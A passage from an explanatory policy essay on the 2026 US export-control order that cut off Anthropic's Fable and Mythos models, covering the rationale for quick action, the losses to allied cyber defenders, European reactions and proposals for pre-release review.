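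If Christakis is right, the nationality rule served a purpose only because Anthropic could not comply without also shutting the models down for Americans. A company that checked its users' nationality could have complied and left most of the safety risk in place.

### The case for acting quickly

The warning came from Amazon, which had good reason not to raise a false alarm. It invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if the model came off the market. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

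Hoefer gives a more general reason to act quickly. A government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof might mean acting too late. The newsletter writer mtslive suspects in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Fable was less risky than many open-weight models, but still gives officials some benefit of the doubt because they were acting on an urgent warning from a trusted company.

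These arguments justify a short pause for experts to check the claim. They are less convincing for a shutdown of more than two weeks, because testers could have compared Fable with older models early on. They are weaker still for Mythos, since the government could have kept access open for approved defenders during its investigation. Anthropic might have avoided the letter by pausing Fable for a weekend, although that would have encouraged officials to demand the same whenever a competitor or investor raised an alarm.

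### What allied defenders lost

Woodward and Rogoyski think countries need leading models for cyber defence. Some evidence for this comes from July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

The same skills make attacks cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country without leading models to a small organisation that runs old software, faces better-equipped attackers and cannot afford better defences. In June 2026, another government's decision suddenly put any ally that had relied on Mythos in that position.

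The order made no exception for close allies. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". NATO lost access without notice. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access to Mythos only days before the order. American defenders also lost access, including, Defense One reports, red teams at the National Security Agency, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses.

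How much the order hurt defenders depends on facts that both sides used selectively. If other models were as good as Fable at finding flaws, as Anthropic and its supporters said, defenders could switch to those models for much of their work. Officials could not easily call Mythos uniquely powerful and also treat its loss as minor. The most consistent reading is that Amazon's technique exposed common skills, while Mythos had rarer ones. If so, Glasswing partners lost far more than ordinary Fable users.

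Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, so the lasting damage is probably to trust. A hospital or power company that builds its defences around a foreign model now has to plan for losing it suddenly, even if the supplier has met its contract.

French politicians from several parties called the order proof that Europe needed its own AI, and many urged more support for the French developer Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron told other G7 leaders that the American reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. Christakis rejects the popular description of the order as a kill switch aimed at Europe, because Americans lost access to the models too. He also notes that European governments have long wanted authorities to step in when a powerful model's safeguards fail.

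The order could change European plans without targeting Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe, though an ally, built Galileo at great expense. Copying the leading AI models would be harder, because training costs rise every year and the United States and China control most of the computing power.

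They recommend two cheaper forms of protection. Allied governments could negotiate guarantees of access with the US government instead of relying on contracts with companies. They could also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no foreign official can switch them off. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are weaker at cyber tasks than the leading American models. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing the next generation.

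### Review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system for such models when Lutnick sent his letter. Developers can give officials a model up to 30 days before release, and the two sides can then choose trusted partners for early access. According to the R Street Institute, Trump dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after companies complained, and the final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

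Lutnick's letter came only ten days later and made the system look less voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider the process quite optimal.

Early review would have given testers time to examine Fable before hundreds of millions of people could use it, but it would not have prevented this dispute by itself. Anthropic had already tested Fable's safeguards with the government and Britain's AI Security Institute, and Amazon still found something new within days. Officials also need to say beforehand which findings would delay a release. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick publicly explained lifting the controls by saying the government had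 worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can learn little from that about what they would have to do.

In September 2026 the White House added an accord with AI companies, which is also voluntary. Neither the executive order nor the accord removes BIS's power to send another letter.

Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to write rules for testing and approving the most advanced models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is open and based on technical evidence. Such a law could apply to both American and foreign users, so officials would no longer have to call the use of a dangerous model an export to stop it.
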